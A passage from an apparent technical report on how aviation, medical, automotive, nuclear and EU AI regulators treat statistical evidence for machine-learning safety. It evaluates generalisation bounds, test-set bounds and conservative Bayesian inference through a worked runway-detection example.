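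*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* states that aviation does not yet have a certification process for AI-based systems, and that existing standards for aircraft systems and software are insufficient for developing them.

Several documents intended to fill the gap are in preparation.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | published guidance, not binding |
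| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | proposed specifications |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | draft guidance, comments closed on 12 August |
| Second Notice of Proposed Amendment | planned for 2026 | would adapt the specifications to each aviation domain |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | planned for the end of 2026 | industry standard in preparation |

Before EASA changes its rules, it consults on a draft called a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of technology. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the second NPA will carry this general framework into the rules for each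 domain. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that EASA was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

An objective in a Concept Paper may not become a rule in the same words. EASA carried some objectives into the NPA unchanged and moved others to a different part of the framework, according to slides it presented in November 2025.

Proposed Issue 03 is the last Concept Paper EASA plans under its current AI roadmap. EASA has extended it to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with nobody present. In a paper for a conference on 7–11 September, EASA still referred to it as "proposed".

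In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, mainly at the German Aerospace Center, compared the two issues. They report that Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, an objective to meet in advance, and SU-LM-14, an objective to meet afterwards. They also report that SU-LM-14 replaces the old LM-14.

If their reading is right, the split solves the timing problem. Developers could use SU-LM-14 for evidence that exists only after training, such as a test-set bound or perhaps a PAC-Bayes certificate. Christensen and colleagues propose to meet SU-LM-14 by checking every possible input of a small collision-avoidance system. They add that bounds from learning theory are still too loose to satisfy S-LM-06 for large networks, so the runway developers would still be unable to meet that objective unless EASA accepted something else. One possibility is a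 test plan that fixes the number of images and the permitted number of errors before training starts.

The prefixes appear to stand for supervised and unsupervised learning. If so, S-LM-06 would apply only to systems trained on labelled data, and developers of unsupervised systems would no longer need a bound in advance.

EASA has also used wording that does not mention bounds. In September, it suggested questions to other aviation authorities, including how the applicant verifies that the model has the required "generalisation and robustness properties". A good test could answer that question. EASA also suggested that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A bound on the error rate would matter much less for such a tool. This exemption would not help the runway network, because a crew with the time and visibility to verify every answer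 would have little need for the network.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. It separates *learned* AI, which is fixed before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service, and it favours starting with lower-stakes applications. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods. Until those methods exist, applicants have to agree the evidence with the FAA project by project, so they would have to negotiate the use of a theoretical bound. The FAA has seen one proposed, in a study it carried out with Daedalean, for which Balduzzi and colleagues worked out an example of a guarantee.

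American industry also has a standard, ASTM F3269, for limiting the damage an unpredictable component can do. Its title refers to "bounding" the behaviour of complex functions, but in a different sense from a generalisation bound. A simple monitor checks the complex function and hands control to a trusted backup if the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. This works well if the monitor can detect a bad output. It could detect guidance that would steer the aircraft away from the runway, but to correct a network that had missed a vehicle, it would need its own means of detecting vehicles.

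Working group WG-114 of the European body EUROCAE and committee G-34 of its American counterpart SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. They published a statement of concerns in 2021. The standard is due at the end of 2026, according to workshop slides by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-related systems. EASA has said that it will draw on this work to complete its anticipated means of compliance, so the standard could affect what evidence applicants offer in both Europe and the United States.

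Applicants have begun to prepare for the forthcoming standard. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier certification argument for a drone collision-avoidance system, with evidence matched to the standard's objectives. The evidence included formal verification of generalisation, which is a proof about the network's answers rather than a statistical estimate. Christensen and colleagues also note that engineers have so far fitted machine learning into the conventional aviation process only up to level C, for selected applications such as reading runway signs. The runway network would probably need a higher level if missing an obstruction could destroy the aircraft.

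### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or cleared far more machine-learning products than any aviation authority, and it relies on studies of how they perform. Its regulations define "valid scientific evidence" for a device as evidence from well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories, and significant human experience with a marketed device. All of these are observations of the device or its patients, so a theorem about training data could support an application but could hardly replace a study.

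The FDA's 2018 decision on IDx-DR shows what this evidence looks like. The system examines retinal photographs for diabetic damage and gives a result without a doctor reading them. Its developer froze the software and then tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, 819 of whom had results that could be analysed.

| | Patients | Correct results | Observed error | Exact upper limit, 95% confidence |
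|---|---|---|---|---|
| With more than mild disease | 198 | 173 | 12.6% | about 17% |
| Without it | 621 | 556 | 10.5% | about 13% |

The limits in the last column come from the same binomial formula as the runway network's 0.097%. The study avoided two of the runway test's faults. It reported missed disease and false alarms separately, so a program that always answered "healthy" could not have passed. It also counted patients rather than photographs, although the system uses four photographs of each patient.

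These error rates are more than a hundred times what the runway requirement permits. The FDA could accept them because it weighs benefits against risks. Many people with diabetes do not have their eyes examined as often as they should, so they can benefit even from a test that misses one serious case in eight. Here a fairly loose limit is enough, provided it is valid.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the FDA recommended test data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients. It also asked for the uncertainty of the results and for separate results on important patient groups. Separate results require more data, as they did for the runway network.

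Many AI devices reach the US market without a new clinical trial, because the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA also lets a manufacturer agree a plan for future changes, including retraining, and then make them without a new application. Each retrained network needs its own test, and a manufacturer who reuses the same test set for every version will gradually weaken the limit that the test puts on the error rate. A bound that stayed valid through many updates would be useful if its developer could show that it was tight enough.

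### Road vehicles

US federal law has no approval step for a new car. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates and orders recalls afterwards. A manufacturer might use a generalisation bound internally or in court, but not to obtain federal approval.

Many other countries require *type approval*, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The system has to avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. For a car that cuts in ahead, the guidance includes a simple mathematical model of that driver, with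 a reaction delay of 0.75 seconds. The approval therefore uses theory to set the pass mark for particular scenarios, not to estimate how often the system's vision will fail.

For fully driverless vehicles, the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 comes closer to a bound, with an indicative criterion of one fatality per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate on the road takes 30 million hours without a fatality. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need 125 days, which a large company could manage after launch but hardly before it. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria and has to show that the vehicle meets them, using a combination of simulation, track tests and road tests. A bound on the vision system's errors could help show this, but the manufacturer would have to link errors in single images to deaths per hour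 through a chain of uncertain factors like the one in the runway calculation.

Standards are more detailed but not binding by themselves. ELISA lists two from the International Organization for Standardization: ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on safety and AI in road vehicles, and the draft ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety in general.

### Nuclear safety systems

Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with statistical evidence about software. A reactor's protection system often goes unused for years, but it must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Its reliability is measured as the probability that it fails when needed. This is a true error in the sense used here, where the inputs are the emergencies the system might face, each weighted by how likely it is.

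Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for two kinds of evidence about computer-based safety systems: *production excellence*, meaning that the developers followed good practice throughout, and *independent confidence building*, in which people outside the development team examine and test the finished product. Independent confidence building can include statistical testing on simulated emergencies. Showing that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. This calculation is the same as a test-set bound, and it requires independent tests that resemble real emergencies.

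Convention limits the reliability a licensee can claim, however good the evidence. The international standard IEC 61226 suggests that about 1 failure in 10,000 demands may be an appropriate limit for a single system that depends on software, even software of the highest quality. Plants that need a lower probability of failure add a second system of a different design. An applicant with a theorem that bounded a neural network's probability of failure at 1 in 10 million would therefore have difficulty getting credit for it.

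The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been more sceptical of quantitative evidence. In the 2011 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.152, which covers computers in safety systems, the Commission's staff did not endorse quantitative reliability goals as the sole means of meeting the reliability requirements. They based acceptance on deterministic criteria for the hardware and software. Under that policy, an application could include a generalisation bound but could not rely on it alone.

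In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published a paper advising developers on AI in nuclear applications. It does not change any country's licensing rules. The regulators suggest paying particular attention to how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. These two factors also determine how low an error rate the applicant would have to prove.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

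The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level in the instructions for use. Providers must also test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. For example, a threshold might be an error rate of at most 1%, and a test-set bound is an obvious way to show that a system meets it. The Act lets the provider choose an appropriate metric and threshold, so it allows theoretical bounds but gives them no special status.

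Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act, or have an outside body do so, and then declare conformity and register the system. Providers who follow an official harmonised standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2026 most of these standards were still being prepared, and the three drafts open for public comment covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Providers then had no harmonised standard to follow on how many test cases make an accuracy figure credible.

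### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat services, do not need a licence before release in the EU. The AI Act classes the most capable ones as models with *systemic risk*. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

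The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories promise to evaluate their models with high scientific rigour. The Code's example methods include question sets, simulations, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Under the Code, evaluations should also have *external validity*, meaning their results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. This resembles EASA's interest in generalisation to operational data, but a provider has to argue for external validity based on how realistic the tests are. A compression bound for the training distribution would not help much, since risky requests may be rare or absent there.

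The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for the evidence. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, providers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements could matter as much to a statistical claim as its formula, because somebody has to know how many versions of a model the developers tested before reporting a result.

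State laws in the US likewise rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Neither law requires developers to prove a particular error rate to the state before releasing a model.

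A developer could include a generalisation bound in such a report, but it would provide little evidence about the risks the California law targets. That law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A low average rate of harmful replies does not rule out such an incident, because a determined user may need only one sufficiently dangerous answer.

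Publishing a bound could also create legal risk. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. There is an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but a developer might have trouble claiming it after advertising a 95% guarantee for a model's behaviour in use while knowing that the test prompts did not resemble real requests.

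## What a bound must show to count as evidence

EASA asks applicants for generalisation bounds but does not list the conditions that would make a bound convincing. Safety engineers have long thought about what makes evidence convincing, mostly in their work on assurance cases, and many of their demands apply directly to bounds.

### A bound inside an assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is an observation that supports a claim, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

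Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way to write such cases. When a claim rests on testing, they separate the facts in the test report from the conclusion that someone draws from them. For the runway network, the report supports the claim that the network made 12 errors on 20,000 held-out images. A second step uses the binomial formula to infer that the true error is at most 0.097%, with 95% confidence. This inference needs *side claims*, extra conditions without which the conclusion does not follow:

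- The images are independent and come from the distribution of the ODD.
- The labels are correct.
- The developers tested the same network that they will install.
- The developers have not left out any other test results.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term *defeater* for anything that would break a step, and they expect the applicant to search for defeaters and deal with each one. Wrong labels are an example. If the people who labelled the images and the network both overlooked the same ten vehicles in haze, the test report would count those ten errors as correct answers. Counting them correctly would raise the total from 12 errors to 22 and the limit to about 0.16%, and the network would fail.

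*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, provides a six-stage process, from safety requirements to deployment, with an argument pattern for each stage. Engineers have used such patterns for an object detector (*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, 2025) and for a car's emergency brake (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). According to the paper on the brake, the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, so a bound would be a small part of the whole case.

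In AMLAS, a bound belongs in the fifth stage, verification. For each safety requirement, the developers must offer at least one line of argument, which can be testing, formal verification or another approach that they justify. A test-set bound fits under testing, but a VC or PAC-Bayes bound would have to be justified as another approach. Verification should show that the model works on inputs that were absent during development, and Hawkins and colleagues require it to be sufficiently independent of development. A VC or PAC-Bayes bound computed from the developers' own training images fits that requirement poorly, although an outside team could at least check the images and the calculation.

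Burton looks at where a piece of evidence fits in the chain of causes that leads to an accident. A cause such as missing training data creates an *insufficiency* in the model, for instance poor performance in low sun. Certain inputs then trigger an error, which may become a safety-related failure. Burton divides evidence into four categories:

1. direct measurements of the failure rate
2. evaluations of the model's insufficiencies
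3. measures that catch errors during operation
4. measures that improve the design.

A test-set bound is a direct measurement. A bound based on the size (norm) of the weights would at best help to evaluate an insufficiency, and Burton wants any property used this way to correlate clearly with safety-related failures. Norm-based measures often lack this correlation. Burton also holds that no single category of evidence is normally sufficient. Even a good combination leaves a "leap of faith" from the evidence to the system's real performance, which the applicant should make as small as possible.

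### The number, the model and the loss

The seven tests below are a synthesis of the assurance literature and of the problems bounds have had in practice, and no standard contains them.

The upper limit on the error rate must be below the maximum the system can tolerate, and that maximum has to come from a safety analysis of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be only 80% accurate, in a car that takes the majority answer over several frames. An upper limit of 15% would be low enough for that detector but 150 times too high for the runway network.

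The bound must also cover the model that the applicant will install. Bloomfield and Rushby make this one of the conditions of a sound test. The runway developers can satisfy it by converting the network for the aircraft's computer and then running it on the test images there.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, derive a bound that misses the installed model in a less obvious way. They start from *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much a model's loss can change when someone replaces one training example. Verification software follows every parameter value that training could reach after such a replacement and computes an upper limit on the change. The theorem uses a smoothed version of this limit, B, which also allows for other training sets but gives less weight to those that differ more from the observed one. With probability at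 least 1 − δ,

average generalisation gap ≤ B × exp( β√( n ln(1/δ) / 2 ) + nβ²/8 ).

The number β sets how fast that weight falls. With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9.

The average on the left runs over all the training sets the developers could have drawn, so the theorem concerns the training procedure and not the one network it produced. If training always reached zero training error, the gap would equal the true error. To guarantee that at most 5% of training sets lead to a network with true error above 0.1%, the average would then have to be at most 0.005%. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a looser version for the model actually trained.

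The loss in the theorem has to count the failures that matter. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts eye patients into four levels of urgency. Sending an urgent case home for observation is much worse than confusing two neighbouring levels. In one comparison, the model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times and a specialist did so 20 times. A bound on the overall error rate would not meet the requirement, but a separate bound on that mistake would.

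### Assumptions, choices and recomputation

Someone other than the applicant must be able to check the assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues also want the system to keep monitoring the most important assumptions in operation. In their example, a car may use its pedestrian detector only in daylight, so it measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. One assumption behind Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's bound can be checked. The bound is finite only if training is confined to a limited range of parameter values, and the software verifies this. By contrast, if an applicant assumes that the total variation distance between test images and real landings is below 0.0005, nobody can measure whether that is true.

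Checking an assumption may show that it is false. For example, a regulator can tell from flight records alone that the 20,000 runway images come from only 200 approaches, so the images are not independent.

The applicant must account for the prior and for every choice made during development. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if its developers may ignore the failures along the way. They therefore replace the claim "passed N tests" with the claim that the system passed N tests in succession and nobody observed any other failures. The runway developers could meet the requirement by depositing their prior and test plan with the regulator before anyone collects the images, and by reporting every attempt. Zhu and colleagues' bounds for reasoning tasks may not meet it, since their prior is a public language model that could have learned from the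 same problems. The requirement covers even minor settings such as β, which Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's theorem requires to be fixed independently of the data. A developer who tries twenty values of β and reports the lowest bound therefore has to divide δ among all twenty.

A third party must be able to recompute the bound. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition of certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets its requirements. It is hard to see how a third party could give that assurance for a bound it cannot reproduce. Christensen and colleagues released the networks, tables and code for their collision-avoidance systems, and note that earlier studies of the same approach had not disclosed the details needed to repeat them. A company would not have to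 publish as much if it gave the regulator access.

The third party has to check the proof as well as the calculation, because recomputing the number is not enough if the theorem behind it is wrong. Anyone with the ImageNet images can reproduce Than and Phan's figures, but a program that memorises its training images is a counterexample to their theorem. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker point out that some researchers get tight bounds by approximating a quantity for which the theorem needs a guaranteed limit, so the bound may be false even though the arithmetic is right.

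### Information beyond the test results

A bound offered in addition to a test must add something to the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence is weak unless it would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They mention a measure of this by Kemeny and Oppenheim. If t is the probability of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and f is the probability of seeing it when the claim is false, the weight of the evidence is

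(t − f) / (t + f).

It is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for worthless evidence. Take the claim that the runway network meets its requirement, and let the evidence be a test on 20,000 independent images with at most 12 errors. A network with a true error of 0.03% passes 99% of the time, and one just above 0.1% passes about 4% of the time, so the weight is about 0.92. The VC bound is above 100% for good and bad networks alike, so its weight is zero. (Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to exact values for this measure.)

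A bound can carry a lot of weight by itself and still add nothing to the other evidence. If the test already limits a network's error to 0.097%, a PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.15% for the same network doesn't help the regulator, even if it is valid.

Christensen and colleagues provide an example that meets this standard. They worked with simplified versions of two systems that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. For each system, a large table lists the right advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. They trained small networks to reproduce the tables, ran them on every grid point (about 2 million for the turning system and 36 million for the other), and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of the points for the turning system and 97.77% for the other. With the stored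 corrections, the combined system makes no errors on the grid, which testing only a sample of points could not establish.

This guarantee is narrow. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest grid point, and the simplified turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody could write for all possible photographs of a runway.

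### Three bounds for the runway network

The table shows the results of the seven tests for three bounds. The VC bound and the PAC-Bayes certificate are computed from the 100,000 training images, and the test-set bound from the 20,000 held-out images. The PAC-Bayes prior is centred on the random starting weights, and the network makes 20 errors on the training images.

| Test | VC bound | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound |
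|---|---|---|---|
| Below the required 0.1% | Fails: allows a gap of 118 percentage points | Almost certainly fails: the KL budget is only 38 nats | Passes at 0.097% if the images are independent |
| Covers the installed network | Passes if the developers measure the training error again after conversion | Fails: covers a randomised network | Passes if the developers test the converted network |
| Counts the failures that matter | Fails: treats false alarms and missed obstructions alike | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |
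| Has assumptions that survive a check | Fails: the images come from 1,000 approaches | Fails: the images come from 1,000 approaches | Fails: the images come from 200 approaches |
| Accounts for the prior and all choices | Passes if the class includes every design the developers tried | Passes if records show that the prior came before the images | Passes if the developers tested only this network |
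| Lets a third party recompute it | Passes | Passes with access to the images, both sets of weights and the noise levels | Passes with access to the images and the network |
| Adds to the test results | Fails: above 100% for good and bad networks | Fails: the test gives a lower limit | Does not apply: it is the test result, with an allowance for chance |

None of the three bounds is acceptable as it stands. If the developers correct the test-set bound by counting approaches instead of images, it rises to about 1.75%, which is also too high.

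But the developers can repair their test evidence by showing that the converted network makes no errors on about 3,000 independent approaches, and by testing it separately on blocked runways. Repairing the VC bound would take hundreds of trillions of images. The PAC-Bayes certificate would improve if the developers learned the prior from most of their data, but the calculation would then be close to a held-out test.

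### What δ means

All three bounds have a confidence parameter δ of 0.05, which means the method would fail on at most 5% of repeated draws of data. A regulator may instead want to know the probability that the network in the application is unsafe, which also depends on what kind of networks applicants submit.

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 networks, each on its own set of 20,000 independent images, and passes those that make at most 12 errors. The good networks have a true error rate of 0.03%, and the bad ones have a rate just above the permitted 0.1%.

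| | 900 good and 100 bad networks | 100 good and 900 bad networks |
|---|---|---|
| Good networks that pass | 892 | 99 |
| Bad networks that pass | 4 | 35 |
| Share of passing networks that are bad | 0.4% | 26% |

The test and its δ are the same in both columns, and about 4% of the bad networks pass in each. But in the second column, a quarter of the approved networks do not meet the requirement.

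The regulator has good reason to want the figure in the last row. Passengers will fly with one particular network, and its developers' success rate over hypothetical repetitions does not protect them. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence in a claim by the probability that it is true given the evidence. However, calculating that probability by Bayes's rule requires an estimate of how many submitted networks are bad, which an applicant may well dispute. δ does not depend on such an estimate, and it limits the share of bad networks that pass regardless of who applies.

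A regulator who expects weak applicants can demand a smaller δ. With δ = 0.001, the test allows only 7 errors. On average, fewer than one of the 900 bad networks would then pass, but only 74 of the 100 good ones would.

δ also leaves out any doubt about the assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. δ covers the luck of which images the developers happened to draw. It does not cover the possibility that the labels are wrong or that winter fog is missing from the sample.

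Combining these doubts in one figure is difficult. If a conclusion needs several independent claims to be true, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. Twenty claims at 95% give 36% confidence in the conclusion, and twenty at 99% give 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and found that every one could give implausible results. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence.

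Their framework does not set a pass mark either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies it to the risk that people use AI for cyberattacks, concludes that practitioners have to propose thresholds that suit the system and the risks of deploying it. The regulator should therefore choose δ and decide which doubts it will tolerate before the applicant runs the test.

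### Hazard analysis and false confidence

Kaindl and Kramer have quite strong reasons for wanting to use bounds as numbers in hazard analysis. Safety cases for ordinary software usually contain no failure probability. If a bound supplied one for a learned classifier, the classifier's safety case could be better founded. They propose that developers keep adding training data and recomputing the bound until it is low enough.

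They admit that the procedure uses statistics heuristically and that the compression bound they favoured in 2020 was off by orders of magnitude. They still consider the procedure more reliable than using measured errors alone. But a test-set bound already adds an allowance for chance to the measured errors.

Repeating the procedure until the bound is low enough also makes a false limit more likely, because each round could produce one. After ten rounds with δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one limit is false could be as high as 50%. One solution is to allow round k a failure probability of only δ/(k(k + 1)), since these probabilities never add up to more than δ. In the tenth round, a developer who uses fresh test images each time would then need about 7,700 images without an error, compared with 3,000 for a single test.

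The opposing view is that weak formal evidence makes people more confident than they should be. Hawkins and colleagues come close to this in a warning about formal verification. Software may prove that a network gives the same answer to an image as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but that proof, though correct, shows little about how the network copes with rain. Their warning concerns robustness proofs, so applying it to generalisation bounds is an analogy. It seems a fair one, because "at most 0.1% errors with 95% confidence" is just as easy to mistake for a guarantee about next winter's landings.

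A vacuous bound does little harm in a hazard analysis, because an engineer who enters an error rate of 100% gets a pessimistic result and looks for better evidence. A small bound that depends on a false assumption is more dangerous. If the engineer enters 0.097% for the runway network when the data support only 1.75%, the bound is too low by a factor of 18. The final hazard rate will contain the same mistake, and by then people may have forgotten that the bound depended on the images being independent.

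Assurance 2.0 allows an applicant to set aside minor doubts about evidence once someone has examined them. For the runway network, hardly any doubt about the data is minor, because the limit is only 0.003 percentage points below the requirement. Kaindl and Kramer's proposal would be safer if engineers repeated the hazard calculation under less favourable assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby find such "what if" calculations useful even when nobody trusts the exact probabilities. If the hazard rate is acceptable at both 0.097% and 1.75%, the regulator can approve the network without settling whether the images are independent. If it is acceptable only at 0.097%, the developers need to fly more approaches.

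## How theory can add to held-out testing

The runway developers have a test-set bound of 0.097%. They could also compute a bound from the training images and report whichever is lower, but they would have to divide the permitted failure probability between the two. An equal split gives each bound δ = 0.025, which raises the test-set bound to 0.105%, and the network no longer passes. If the second bound is the VC bound, it would not reverse this result, because it allows a gap of 118 percentage points.

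An uneven split, fixed before anyone sees the results, weakens the test limit much less. With 0.001 for the theoretical bound and 0.049 for the test, the test limit stays at about 0.097%, and the PAC-Bayes budget for a network with no training errors falls only from 91 to 87 nats. But adding the training-set bound helps only if it is below the test limit, and none of the published certificates for deep networks described so far comes close.

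Taking the lower of two bounds also wastes information, because the higher one doesn't affect the result. Bayesian methods can combine weak evidence from development with the evidence from a test.

### Prior confidence and error-free tests

Littlewood and Strigini argued that most of the confidence in ultra-reliable software has to exist before the test. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) turns this argument into a calculation. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for safety-critical software, and Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it further. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applied it to robots for which engineers expect to see no catastrophic failures.

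Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that hardly anyone can justify so much detail. People therefore choose a mathematically convenient prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, the extra assumptions in that prior can determine the conclusion.

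In CBI, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the true error is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Call the developers' goal g, the required maximum error rate r, and the prior confidence that the network meets the goal θ. If g is below r, then after n independent cases without an error, the confidence that the true error is at most r is at least

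θ(1 − g)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ ).

The worst-case prior puts all its probability on two error rates. It puts probability θ on exactly g because, among networks that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is least likely to pass the test without errors. It puts the rest immediately above r, where an unacceptable network is most likely to pass.

For the runway network, r is 1 in 1,000. Suppose the goal is 1 in 10,000.

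| Prior confidence in the goal | Error-free images needed for 95% confidence in the requirement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary test needs about 3,000 images, and CBI needs fewer only if the developers start with more than 56% confidence in the goal. The 95% from CBI is also the probability that this particular network meets the requirement, but that probability is only as reliable as the prior.

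Zhao and colleagues worked out a similar case for self-driving cars, comparing CBI with a widely cited RAND Corporation study. That study found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. Under CBI, the distance falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

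If the assessor has no prior belief about error rates below g, no amount of error-free testing can support a claim below g. The worst-case prior also depends on what the assessor wants to estimate. Estimating the expected failure rate takes a different prior from estimating confidence in a limit, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the prior for confidence makes the result too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) likewise uses different priors for different predictions.

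### When the test finds errors

Even one test error greatly reduces the advantage of a strong prior. The assessor then also has to state the lowest error rate the network could conceivably have, because the worst-case prior concentrates the probability of a good network at that rate. An almost perfect network would hardly ever make an error, so seeing one is strong evidence against the network being that good.

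If the developers have 90% prior confidence in the goal and the network makes one error, they need about 7,700 images in total when the lowest conceivable error rate is one in a million, and about 14,600 when it is one in a billion. The exact binomial limit, which uses no prior, requires only about 4,700. In the self-driving example with a limit of 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles, a single fatal accident raises the required distance from about 190 million miles to 3.9 billion.

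The runway network made 12 errors on its 20,000 test images, whereas a network that met the goal of 1 in 10,000 would be expected to make at most two. With 90% prior confidence in that goal, the confidence that CBI can guarantee that the network meets the requirement is less than 0.1%, although it passes the ordinary test. The test results have refuted the developers' prior. They could have chosen a more modest goal, but it would count as a prior only if they had chosen it before seeing the errors.

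*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that assessors who don't know exactly which kinds of failure occurred use the lowest confidence that any possible combination of those kinds would give. In its example with two failures, the guaranteed confidence grows with further correct classifications under three of its four theorems, but stays at zero under the other, however many follow.

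### Doubts about independence, and new versions

The table assumes independent images, but the developers have only 200 independent approaches. To be 95% confident after 200 approaches without an error, they would have to be 94% confident before the test, so the test would add one percentage point.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend CBI to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. If they doubt it enough, further error-free tests can eventually lower their confidence. An invented example makes this counterintuitive result plausible.

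Suppose an assessor gives 90% probability to a network that errs on 1 image in 10,000 and 9% to one that errs slightly more often than 1 in 1,000. The remaining 1% goes to a bad network whose faults the test can never reveal, because the test images are too similar. After 3,000 images without an error, the assessor's confidence that the network meets the requirement rises to 98%. If there are still no errors, it falls to 92% after 20,000 images and 38% after 50,000. Even the good network should make about five errors in 50,000 images, so the assessor has reason to suspect the test.

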